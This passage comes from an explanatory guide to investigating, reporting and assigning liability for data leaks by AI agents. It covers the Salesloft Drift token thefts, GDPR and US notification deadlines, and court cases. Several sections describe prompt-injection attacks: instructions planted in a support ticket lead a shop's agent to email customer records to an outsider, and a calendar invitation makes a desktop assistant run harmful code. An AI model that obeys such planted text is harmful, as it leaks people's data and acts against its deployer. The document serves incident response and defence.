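5. Follow the data onward to its recipients, to linked accounts, and to any password or reset link it contained. An exposed password needs a search of its own, in the system it opens.

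Staff usually have to repeat some of these steps. For example, if they find a second outside address in the tool calls, they have to return to the third step and search for that address too.

### Could reach, read, sent, received

Notices often use "exposed" or "accessed" for four findings that need different evidence.

| Finding | Evidence for it | For ticket 4127 |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agent could reach | Its permissions during the exposure window | Every customer's record |
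| Data it read | The results of its tool calls | The ticket and customer 882's address |
| Data it sent | Outgoing messages, edited records and web requests | Customer 882's address |
| Data someone is known to have received | A reply that quotes it, or later misuse | None so far |

The mail server's log shows that the email left the shop, but not whether the stranger opened it. The shop therefore can't honestly say that the stranger has the address, but that doesn't justify telling customer 882 that nothing happened.

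A support agent routinely reads customers' records, so reading alone does not necessarily harm anybody. When a thief uses a stolen access token, there is little difference between reading a record and sending it, because the results of each query go straight to the thief.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and, in some cases, support tickets. In August 2025 a thief used Drift's access tokens to enter those customers' Salesforce systems directly. The thief didn't manipulate a model, and the theft would have worked equally well if Drift had contained no AI. But the victims had to work out how far the incident reached, as a company with a manipulated agent would, and several of them published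 what they found.

Google's threat intelligence group reported that the thief exported large amounts of data from many companies between 8 and 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The group judged that the thief mainly wanted credentials, and saw the thief search the stolen data for passwords and for keys to cloud services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The larger figure includes companies that may have lost nothing and the smaller one covers only those that made an announcement, so neither gives the number of victims.

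The fullest account comes from Cloudflare (2025), a company that runs internet infrastructure and used Salesforce for its support tickets, which Salesforce calls cases.

| Date | What the thief did | What it gave the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August | Tried a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, which failed | Nothing |
| 12 August | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system and listed the types of record | A view of what was within reach |
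| 13 August | Ran a broad query on the support cases | Some case data |
| 14 August | Counted accounts, contacts and users; studied how staff handled cases; asked for details of up to 20 users | Mostly totals and background |
| 16 August | Counted the cases | One number |
| 17 August | Exported the text of the cases, then deleted the export job | The case text, without attachments |

The main export job took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The thief then deleted the job, which removed the primary evidence of it, so a company that looked only for surviving export jobs could have concluded that it had lost nothing. Cloudflare reconstructed the job from other logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the deletions had left the logs intact. They advised victims to review what Drift's connection had done, check which queries had run, and ask Salesforce for the thief's exact queries.

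Cloudflare says the exposure was "strictly limited" to the text of support cases, but its own timeline suggests a small exception. On 14 August the thief queried the Salesforce system for the names, email addresses and phone numbers of up to 20 active users, presumably mostly staff. Cloudflare does not say whether the query returned anything. If it did, Cloudflare's statement is not quite accurate, though the loss is minor next to the case text.

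### Secrets in the ticket text

People who ask for technical help often paste in logs, passwords or keys, so a stolen ticket can give access to accounts outside the company that held it. Cloudflare wrote software to search the text of its stolen tickets for strings that looked like its own credentials, and found 104 API tokens, which let programs use a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

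The figure of 104 may be lower than the number of secrets stolen, because Cloudflare designed the search to find Cloudflare credentials. It could have missed a customer's database password or a key for another company's service, which only the customer could have replaced. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat anything they had ever shared in a support case as compromised.

The failed attempt of 9 August came three days before the thief first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, so the token did not come from any login to that system that Cloudflare knows of. Cloudflare could not establish where the thief got it, but suggested it might have come from another Drift customer. If so, the thief was using one company's stolen data to try accounts at another while the exports were still going on.

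### How the estimate widened

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft first said on its *Trust Center* that the issue did not affect Drift customers without a Salesforce connection. In a later notice there, it said it had "determined" this and had notified all affected customers.

Google contradicted the first of those statements on 28 August. The thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects Drift to mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google then cancelled the email tokens, about eight days after the Salesforce tokens were cancelled. A company that used only Drift Email and believed Salesloft's early notices would have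 had no reason to search its mailboxes in the meantime.

Nobody notified Elastic, a software company, that it was affected, but it searched anyway. Its Salesforce system was untouched. However, the thief might have been able to read one inbox through Drift Email, and that inbox contained a few messages with credentials that might still have worked. Elastic warned the customers concerned. It does not say that anyone read the mail, only that the thief could have reached it. Salesloft's list of affected customers may have been incomplete, or the thief may never have opened the inbox. Warning people was sensible in either case, because waiting to find out is far riskier than replacing a password.

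Zscaler, a security company, revised its own account twice. Curry (2025), in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident*, published a description of the company's losses on 30 August, then added details of the support-case data on 3 and 7 September. The final list includes case descriptions, resolution notes and data collected from customers. Okta, which sells login systems, found only failed attempts to use a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce system, as The Record reported, so it had no stolen data to trace.

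The known period of the incident also grew. In an early notice, Salesloft dated the incident to 8 to 18 August, a period of 11 days. On 6 September it reported that an intruder had been in its account at GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June, and had later entered Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens there. Salesloft hired Mandiant, an investigation company owned by Google, whose final timeline covers 168 days, from 22 March to 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline.

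The 168 days cover the intrusion at Salesloft. The known thefts from Salesforce all fall in August, so customers' data may not have been leaking for the whole period. But Salesloft has not published when the intruder took the tokens, and a token can work as soon as it is stolen, so a cautious Drift customer would search its logs from 22 March. CyberScoop noted after the September update that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub, and Mandiant's public summary doesn't explain it either.

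In June 2026 the market-research company Klue confirmed a similar breach. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that an intruder got into Klue's connections to other software and reached customers' Salesforce data, including data from the security companies Huntress and Tanium. An organisation can respond to this kind of breach much faster if it already has a list of every outside product that holds a token for its mail or tickets.

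### When ten days of records are missing

Most organisations have less evidence than Cloudflare had. Suppose a retailer's support agent handles 300 tickets a day and the exposure window is 40 days. The agent handled 12,000 tickets in that time, but the retailer has records for only the 9,000 from the last 30 days. Among those, staff find 6 tickets in which the agent sent out private data on a combined 90 different customers.

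The records show 90 affected customers, so 90 is the lower bound. Staff might estimate the rest by assuming that attacks were as frequent in the 3,000 missing tickets as in the recorded ones. There are a third as many missing tickets as recorded ones, so they would contain 2 more attacks and data on 30 more customers, for a total of 120 customers.

That is a fair first guess, but not an upper bound. Even if attacks arrived at random and at a steady rate, the missing days could have had more of them by chance. If 12 attacks had fallen at random across the 40 days, there would be about a 5% chance that 6 or fewer fell in the recorded 30. The missing days could therefore plausibly hold six attacks, three times the estimate.

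Real attacks are also unlikely to arrive at a steady rate. Someone who finds a message that works will probably send it again the same afternoon, and a single success may expose one customer or thousands. At Cloudflare, the thief took the bulk of the data in under four minutes on 17 August. An investigator with perfect records for every other day would have seen a lot of counting and one broad query, and would have extrapolated to a small fraction of the real loss.

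The missing days are usually the oldest, so staff can't treat them as a random sample either. The attacker may have been most active then, or may not have started. Staff can scale up from a sample they choose at random themselves. If they read 600 of the remaining recorded tickets at random and find no further attacks, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 45 of the 9,000 contain an attack they missed. That estimate doesn't cover the missing days, however many recorded tickets staff read.

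An upper bound has to include everyone whose data could have left during the missing days, unless some other record rules them out. Let S be the customers whose data the agent is known to have sent, and P everyone whose data it could have sent without leaving a surviving record. Then

lower bound = |S|

upper bound = |S ∪ P|

where the bars mean the number of people, and anyone in both groups counts once. If the agent could look up all of the retailer's 200,000 customers and no other record survives, the upper bound is 200,000.

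That answer is correct but not very useful, so staff should look for other records that make P smaller. For example, the customer database may keep a log for a year. If that log shows that the agent opened 2,400 customers' records during the missing ten days, and none of the 90 known victims is among them, the upper bound falls to 2,490. The mail server's log might reduce it further if it shows that most outgoing messages went to the customer whose record the agent had just opened.

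The figure of 2,490 depends on having a complete list of the ways data could have got out. P must also include people whose details appeared in the tickets or in the agent's saved notes, since the agent could send those without looking anyone up. If staff searched the 9,000 recorded tickets only for the known message, P must also include customers whose data the agent handled in tickets that nobody has cleared. Meta's upper bound of 20,225 at Instagram had a similar weakness.

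The bounds also cover only customers whose data the agent sent. If one of the tickets contained a password to a shared account, the people who share that account need to be counted separately.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" is worth

A vendor that announces a flaw in its agent will often add that it has no evidence of exploitation. How much this tells customers depends on how likely the vendor was to find such evidence if it existed. Let q be the chance, before any search, that somebody exploited the flaw, and d the chance that the vendor's search would have detected it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of exploitation is

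q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 20%, a search that would catch 90% of cases and finds nothing lowers the chance to about 2.4%. A search that would catch 10% lowers it only to about 18%. A vendor that has not searched can truthfully make the same statement, but the chance stays at 20%.

The phrase means little unless the vendor had records that would show an attack. Those records must cover the whole exposure window, and the vendor must have searched them for every customer or said which customers it left out. It must also have searched for variants of the researcher's sample message as well as the message itself, and explained any matches. A customer can't judge the result without knowing at least which period and systems the vendor searched, and how.

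Some days after the thefts became public, Salesloft said there was "no evidence of any unusual or malicious activity" on its main sales platform, a separate product from Drift. The same notice said that Mandiant was still reviewing the platform. On 6 September, Salesloft reported that the review had found signs of an intruder exploring the platform's environment between March and June. The first statement may have been true when Salesloft made it, but the lack of evidence mostly reflected how little anyone had looked.

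The statement that followed the investigation is much better.

| What a customer needs to know | What Salesloft published |
|---|---|
| Which systems did the search cover? | Staff devices, the live systems at two cloud providers, and the email platform |
| What did it look for? | Known signs of this attacker, use of credentials at risk, and attempts to get round security controls |
| Who searched? | Mandiant, which Salesloft had hired |
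| How far back did the logs go? | Not stated |
| What could an intruder have done without leaving a trace? | Not stated |

Mandiant found no evidence of compromise in the systems listed, and no sign of more than limited exploration in the platform's environment. This is good reason to think the thief did not get far there. The evidence would be stronger if Salesloft had said whether the logs went back to 22 March, because traces of an intruder active in April could have expired before Mandiant arrived in late August. Salesloft also said it had improved Drift's logging after the incident, which suggests the earlier Drift logs had gaps.

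SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft had found no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak, the 2025 Copilot flaw. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was able to fix the flaw "before our customers were impacted", which is a stronger claim, because exploitation could have gone undetected. Neither article describes a search. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and may well have had good records, but without knowing what period it checked or how, customers have to take its conclusion on trust. They could not fully check for themselves, because Copilot's audit log was missing some file accesses at the time.

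The weight to give a statement that no one was affected also depends on who made it. On 3 December 2026, Cato Networks disclosed three more Copilot flaws, all of which Microsoft had fixed by 15 November. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, says under the headline that, according to Microsoft, no customers were affected. The body of the article attributes this only to Cato, which says it knows of no exploitation. Cato's researchers cannot see the records of Microsoft's customers, so they would be unlikely to know. A customer with the default 180 days of Copilot records could check them for signs of exploitation. On the day of the disclosure, those records went back to early June, several weeks before Cato first reported any of the flaws to Microsoft.

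## Who must be told and who is responsible

An organisation often has to report an incident before it knows the full extent. Suppose the online shop is a British company that also sells to customers in France, Spain and the United States. It bought its support agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on a language model that a third company trained. On a Monday, instructions planted in a ticket led the agent to email the records of 60 customers to an outsider. Most of the records contained a name, a home address and past orders. Four also contained an email address and a password, which the customers had pasted into their tickets.

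### One leak and several deadlines

Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the shop is the controller and the vendor is a processor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires each to report, and the UK's version of the law keeps these duties. The table lists the other rules that might apply.

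| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, as processor | The shop | Without undue delay | The vendor becomes aware of the breach |
| The shop, as controller | Data protection authorities, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, where feasible | The shop becomes aware of the breach |
| The shop, as controller | The people affected, if a high risk to them is likely | Without undue delay | The shop becomes aware of the breach |
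| A company with customers in the United States | Residents whose data falls under their state's law, and often the state's attorney general | 30 days in California, 60 in Texas, no fixed number in some states | The company discovers or confirms the breach |
| A company listed in the United States | Investors, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | 4 business days | The company decides that the incident is material |
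| An organisation under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | The national cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident |
| The provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU | The market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, from December 2027 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident |

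The shop would report to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, and would also have to report separately to the French and Spanish authorities. A company with an establishment in the EU can normally deal with one lead authority, but a company with no EU establishment cannot, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.

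The shop should first tell the four customers whose passwords leaked, since a stranger could try those passwords on other websites. The risk to the other 56 is harder to judge, because a leaked address is a nuisance to most people but dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner, and the shop probably doesn't know which customers are in hiding.

American customers might have less right to be notified. State laws typically cover a name combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence number or bank details, and many also cover an email address with its password. A name with a home address and a list of orders usually falls outside these laws. Meta's letters to attorneys general about the Instagram takeovers are an example of a report to the states.

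If the shop were listed on a US stock exchange, it would have to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. An incident involving sixty records would rarely meet that test. The shop would have to make this decision without unreasonable delay, so it could not postpone the reporting deadline by refusing to decide.

NIS2 covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. A shop that sells only its own goods is generally outside it, but the vendor of a hosted agent may count as a cloud provider. Under EU rules from 2024, a suspected malicious compromise of a cloud provider's customer data can count as a significant incident even when few people are affected. The vendor might therefore have to warn an authority within 24 hours, well before the shop's own report is due.

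The AI Act does not yet require an additional report in this case. The delay that the European Commission proposed in 2025 took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the date from which the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists record-keeping and incident reporting among the rules affected. Even once they apply, the rules would not normally cover the shop's agent.

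The amended Act puts the EU's AI Office in sole charge of systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, and the office will receive reports of serious incidents about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This would include an email agent sold by the company that trained its model.

### When it is unclear whether the agent sent anything

The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. After an alarm, the controller may investigate briefly before the 72-hour notification period begins, but it must start investigating promptly.

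At the shop, a detector flags the ticket at 09:00 on Tuesday. At 11:00 on Wednesday, staff find the outgoing emails in the mail server's log. The 72-hour reporting period starts then and includes weekends, so the reports are due by 11:00 on Saturday. If a stranger had written to the shop on Tuesday and attached the records, the period would have started that day, because the message would have left little to investigate.

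Suppose the mail log has a gap. The trace shows that the agent read the planted ticket and looked up 60 customers, but no surviving record shows whether it sent anything. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access as well as disclosure, so lookups induced by an outsider arguably qualify even if the agent sent nothing. If a day or two of searching cannot rule out a leak, the shop should report what it knows and say which records are missing, rather than wait for certainty it may never get.

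Reporting an incident before all the facts are known is fairly safe legally. Article 33 of the GDPR lets a controller supply information in stages, and the EDPB's guidelines say there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Failing to report a breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But an alarm alone does not require a report. If the trace is complete and shows that the agent ignored the ticket, no personal data was compromised.

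Many American states require notice only if someone acquired the data, while others, including New York and Florida, also require it for unauthorised access. If the agent read data but did not send it, notice may therefore be required in one state but not in another.

A vendor that is slow to report a leak also delays the warning to customers. If the vendor discovers the leak on Monday but tells the shop on Friday, the shop's 72 hours start on Friday under the EDPB's approach. The shop meets its deadline if it reports by the following Monday, but by then its customers have gone a week without a warning. "Without undue delay" is too vague to prevent this, so the shop's contract should set a fixed number of hours for the vendor to report a leak.

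### A longer EU deadline, proposed but not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring controllers to report a breach to the authority only if it is likely to put people at high risk, and giving them 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). The EU's data protection bodies supported both changes, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

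Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want each country to have one place for reporting incidents, instead of the Commission's single EU portal (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported on 3 November that no obligation had yet changed.

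If the Commission's version became law, the shop's French and Spanish deadlines would move from Saturday to Sunday. Without the four passwords, the shop might not have to report to those authorities. The British deadline would still be Saturday, because the UK makes its own rules.

### The case for holding the deployer responsible

Reporting a breach does not determine who must pay for it. A court cannot order an AI agent to pay, because the agent has no legal personality. In law, "agent" instead means a person or company with authority to act for another.

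The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after the trip, and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal said this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

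The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer, not a chatbot that an outsider had manipulated. It would help a customer whom the shop's agent had misled about a refund, but the 60 customers could use it only to rebut a claim by the shop that its software is a separate party. A German court reached a similar result in September 2025, when it provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group's funding.

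Data regulators also begin with the deployer. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, asks in *Agentic artificial intelligence* what the relationships would be if people did the same work without an agent. A company that hired an outside firm to answer its customers would be the controller and the firm a processor, and replacing the firm's staff with software changes neither role. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes the guidance as separating execution, which an agent can perform by itself, from responsibility, which remains with the organisation.

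The ICO says that organisations remain responsible for agents they develop, deploy or integrate, but it lists the division of roles along the supply chain as a new risk. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO did not intend its January 2026 report as formal guidance.

Singapore's framework for agents, announced in January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is advisory and does not create liability. According to Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, deployers should remain accountable for what their agents do and should agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a later update distinguishes the duties of platform providers from those of companies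 that build the system or app.

This approach makes sense because the shop chose to use an agent, gave it access to every customer's record and saved money on staff. Customers also know the shop but may never have heard of the vendor. However, the shop cannot inspect the model or change the vendor's code, and it may not understand the default settings. ServiceNow's customers, for example, often did not realise that their agents could enlist one another.

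### When the vendor or the model developer should pay

A vendor has a weaker case for blaming the deployer when the vendor made the mistake. The vendor can also protect all its customers with one patch, which no single deployer can do. Under the GDPR, a vendor acting as a processor is liable to the people affected if it broke the rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If the vendor and the deployer are both partly responsible, an affected person can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

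Regulators can also fine a vendor directly. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, an IT supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million for weak security before a ransomware attack. It was the ICO's first fine against a data processor.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens applicants. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to it. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a vendor whose product decides on refunds or password resets may bear more legal responsibility than one whose product only drafts replies.

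Causation is still hard to prove. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's advisory council on AI, CIANum, gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong recipient. Several companies may have built parts of the system, and a claimant would have to find out where the error began. The council calls the chains of responsibility blurred, while the Spanish authority gives a clearer account, but the two bodies are mostly answering different questions. The controller must comply with data protection law whatever went wrong, but how the cost is finally divided depends on whose mistake caused the leak.

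The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, so claimants have to rely on general law. The council notes that in France this includes liability for fault, for things under one's control and for breach of contract.

A new EU product liability directive will help some claimants. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove negligence. An agent sold before that date stays under the old rules, though a substantial update, such as a change of model, could bring it under the new ones.

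The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss does not qualify by itself, so the shop's 60 customers could not claim under the directive for their leaked addresses. Someone whose personal agent followed a planted instruction and deleted years of private mail might have a claim, but the shop would not, because it is a business.

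Only the model developer can make the model itself harder to manipulate, but it doesn't choose the deployer's tools or permissions. The new directive can make it liable as the maker of a defective component. In May 2025, the judge in a Florida case about a teenager's death allowed a similar claim against Google to proceed. The family alleged that Google had contributed a component to the chatbot app Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

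Developers have also won in court. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false accusation that ChatGPT had generated about him, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the accusation did not believe it. A warning protects a developer less when an agent acts, because the people harmed may never have seen it, and the shop's customers did not agree to the developer's terms.

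### The user and the attacker

A person who connects a mailbox to an agent grants the permission that an attacker later misuses, and may also have turned off requests for approval. But most users can't see planted text or judge how well an agent resists it, and the product may encourage them to connect everything, which weakens the case for holding them responsible. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activity, so someone who uses an agent on a private mailbox does not become a controller of their friends' messages.

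At work, the employer is usually responsible for the data. Dana used the shop's agent as the shop intended and did nothing wrong. An employee who connects a work mailbox to an unapproved agent is more at fault, and the Spanish authority warns that unqualified staff can now easily build such agents. The customers would still have a claim against the employer if it had failed to control access to their data. An employer is not always liable when an employee deliberately steals data. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons did not have to compensate staff whose payroll data a resentful employee had published.

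The attacker is the most to blame but usually the hardest to hold responsible. Planting instructions to steal data is probably a crime in most countries, but the police often cannot identify who did it. The victims then seek compensation from the companies, which may argue that they were victims too.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when a data controller is liable for a cyberattack, after criminals had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. To avoid paying compensation for harm caused by a criminal, the controller has to show that it was in no way responsible.

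The people affected must still prove that they suffered damage. In January 2024 the same court considered a case in which staff at a German electronics shop gave one customer's documents to another and recovered them within about half an hour. The court held that the first customer's fear of misuse was not enough for compensation if the second demonstrably never learned what the documents contained. Evidence that the outsider never opened the agent's email could therefore reduce what the online shop has to pay, but it would not excuse the shop from reporting the leak.

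Similar questions arise under South Korean law, according to Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer writing in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026). A company is not automatically liable for a hack, but using a famous company's AI is no defence. A dispute will centre on whether the company's protection matched the risk and whether excessive permissions made the harm worse.

### What contracts and insurance cover

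Contracts determine how much of the loss a deployer can pass on. Consumer terms usually let it pass on little. In the versions published in late 2025, Anthropic made users responsible for the actions its services took for them, and OpenAI's standard terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the previous 12 months' payments. Consumer law in the EU and elsewhere restricts such clauses. Vendors change their terms often, so a customer should save the version in force on the day of an incident.

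Business contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees, sometimes with a higher limit for data breaches. If a shop pays £500 a month and a leak costs it £40,000, a one-year limit leaves it with £34,000 of the loss, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Vendors' promises to pay customers' legal costs usually cover copyright claims over what a model writes, not harm from what an agent does.

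Lee advises companies to agree with the vendor in advance on when it must report an incident, which records it must hand over, how it will fix weaknesses and how the two parties will share damages. Even if the vendor promises to take responsibility, the company deploying the agent still has its own legal duties. The records clause may be the most valuable, because without the vendor's logs the company may be unable to prove who was at fault.

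Insurers disagree about whether to cover losses caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. But the cyber insurer Coalition extended its policies in 2024 to cover security failures caused by AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for AI systems that perform worse than they did at the start. That cover might not apply to an agent that was just as easy to manipulate when it was first used.

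If a manipulated agent sends money, the deployer's insurance may not cover the loss. American appeals courts have disagreed over whether insurance against computer fraud covers a company whose staff send money because of a deceptive email. In 2016 one court ruled against the oil company Apache, and in 2018 another made an insurer cover a loss of about $4.8 million at the software company Medidata. An insurer could argue that a manipulated agent is like the deceived employee, because nobody broke in and the company's own software made the payment with valid permission. Before giving an agent access to money, a deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers such losses.

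### Whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a defect

In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that a calendar invitation could make Anthropic's Claude desktop app run harmful code on a user's computer. The attack required the user to have installed extensions that could read the calendar and run commands, and to ask Claude in vague terms to deal with recent calendar events. Anthropic declined to fix this and said it fell outside its threat model, since users choose which extensions to install and what those extensions may do. LayerX blamed the software's design, which let Claude pass text from a low-risk source like a calendar to a tool with full control of the computer, with no barrier between the two.

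ServiceNow took a position like Anthropic's when it told AppOmni that its agents were working as intended. David C's view that language models are inherently confusable supports part of that position, because a court could hardly require a model that always resists prompt injection if nobody knows how to build one.

But vendors sell whole products, and they can fix many weaknesses in them without solving prompt injection, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak and OpenAI did with the leak in Codex. A more useful test is whether ordinary software under the vendor's control could have blocked the harmful act while leaving the feature usable. In LayerX's demonstration, the app could at least have asked the user before text from a calendar led to a command, so the lack of a barrier looks like a defect.

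The same test can put the responsibility on the deployer. If the shop turned off a setting that restricted the agent to the logged-in customer's record, and the vendor had explained that setting clearly and turned it on by default, the shop created the danger. If the setting was off by default and the manual mentioned it once, the vendor has a much weaker argument that the shop is responsible.

The EU's new directive does not mention prompt injection, but several of its rules favour the critics. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements. Under the directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, a warning does not cure a defect. A vendor can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect while the vendor controlled the product. That will be difficult for a weakness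 that vendors have discussed publicly for years, even if nobody could have fixed it. An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the vendor's liability.

Vendors could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent to resist every attack. Courts in many American states would ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed. Research on defences could become evidence for both sides. AgentSentry, for example, stopped most attacks but slowed the agent down. A court would have to decide whether a vendor that left out such a defence had made a reasonable compromise or saved money at its customers' expense.

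### What an organisation should be able to show about its own conduct

After the Bulgarian ruling, a controller in the EU should expect to have to prove that it took care. Regulators' guidance and the disputes above suggest which facts it will need, and it has to collect most of them before an incident.

- Why the agent had each permission. Lee recommends separating the right to view from the right to change, and the right to draft from the right to send. The shop should be able to explain why an agent that answered questions about parcels could open every customer's record.
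- Which companies handled the data and in what role. The AEPD expects the controller to document the data flows and identify each third party. A diagram that a lawyer draws after the leak is much weaker evidence than one the shop approved before launch.
- What it knew about the danger. The AEPD also recommends running tests and studying incidents reported by other controllers, where the possible impact on people justifies it. If a researcher had demonstrated the same attack on the same product in May, the shop should be able to show what it did in June.
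- Which protections did not depend on the model, with dated tests of each. This includes any default setting that staff changed, who changed it and why.
- What the agent did in each task. CIANum recommends a trace of the data used, the agents and outside services involved, and the order of their exchanges, partly so that investigators can establish who was responsible.
- When staff learned each fact and what they did next. The record should give the time of the first alarm, the moment they became reasonably certain, the time they stopped the agent and the reasons for any late report. The GDPR requires a controller to document every breach, including those it decides not to report.
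- Whether human approval was real. Singapore's updated framework recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie. If an employee approved all 700 of the agent's requests in a year, most of them within two seconds, the shop will struggle to persuade a court that anybody was checking.
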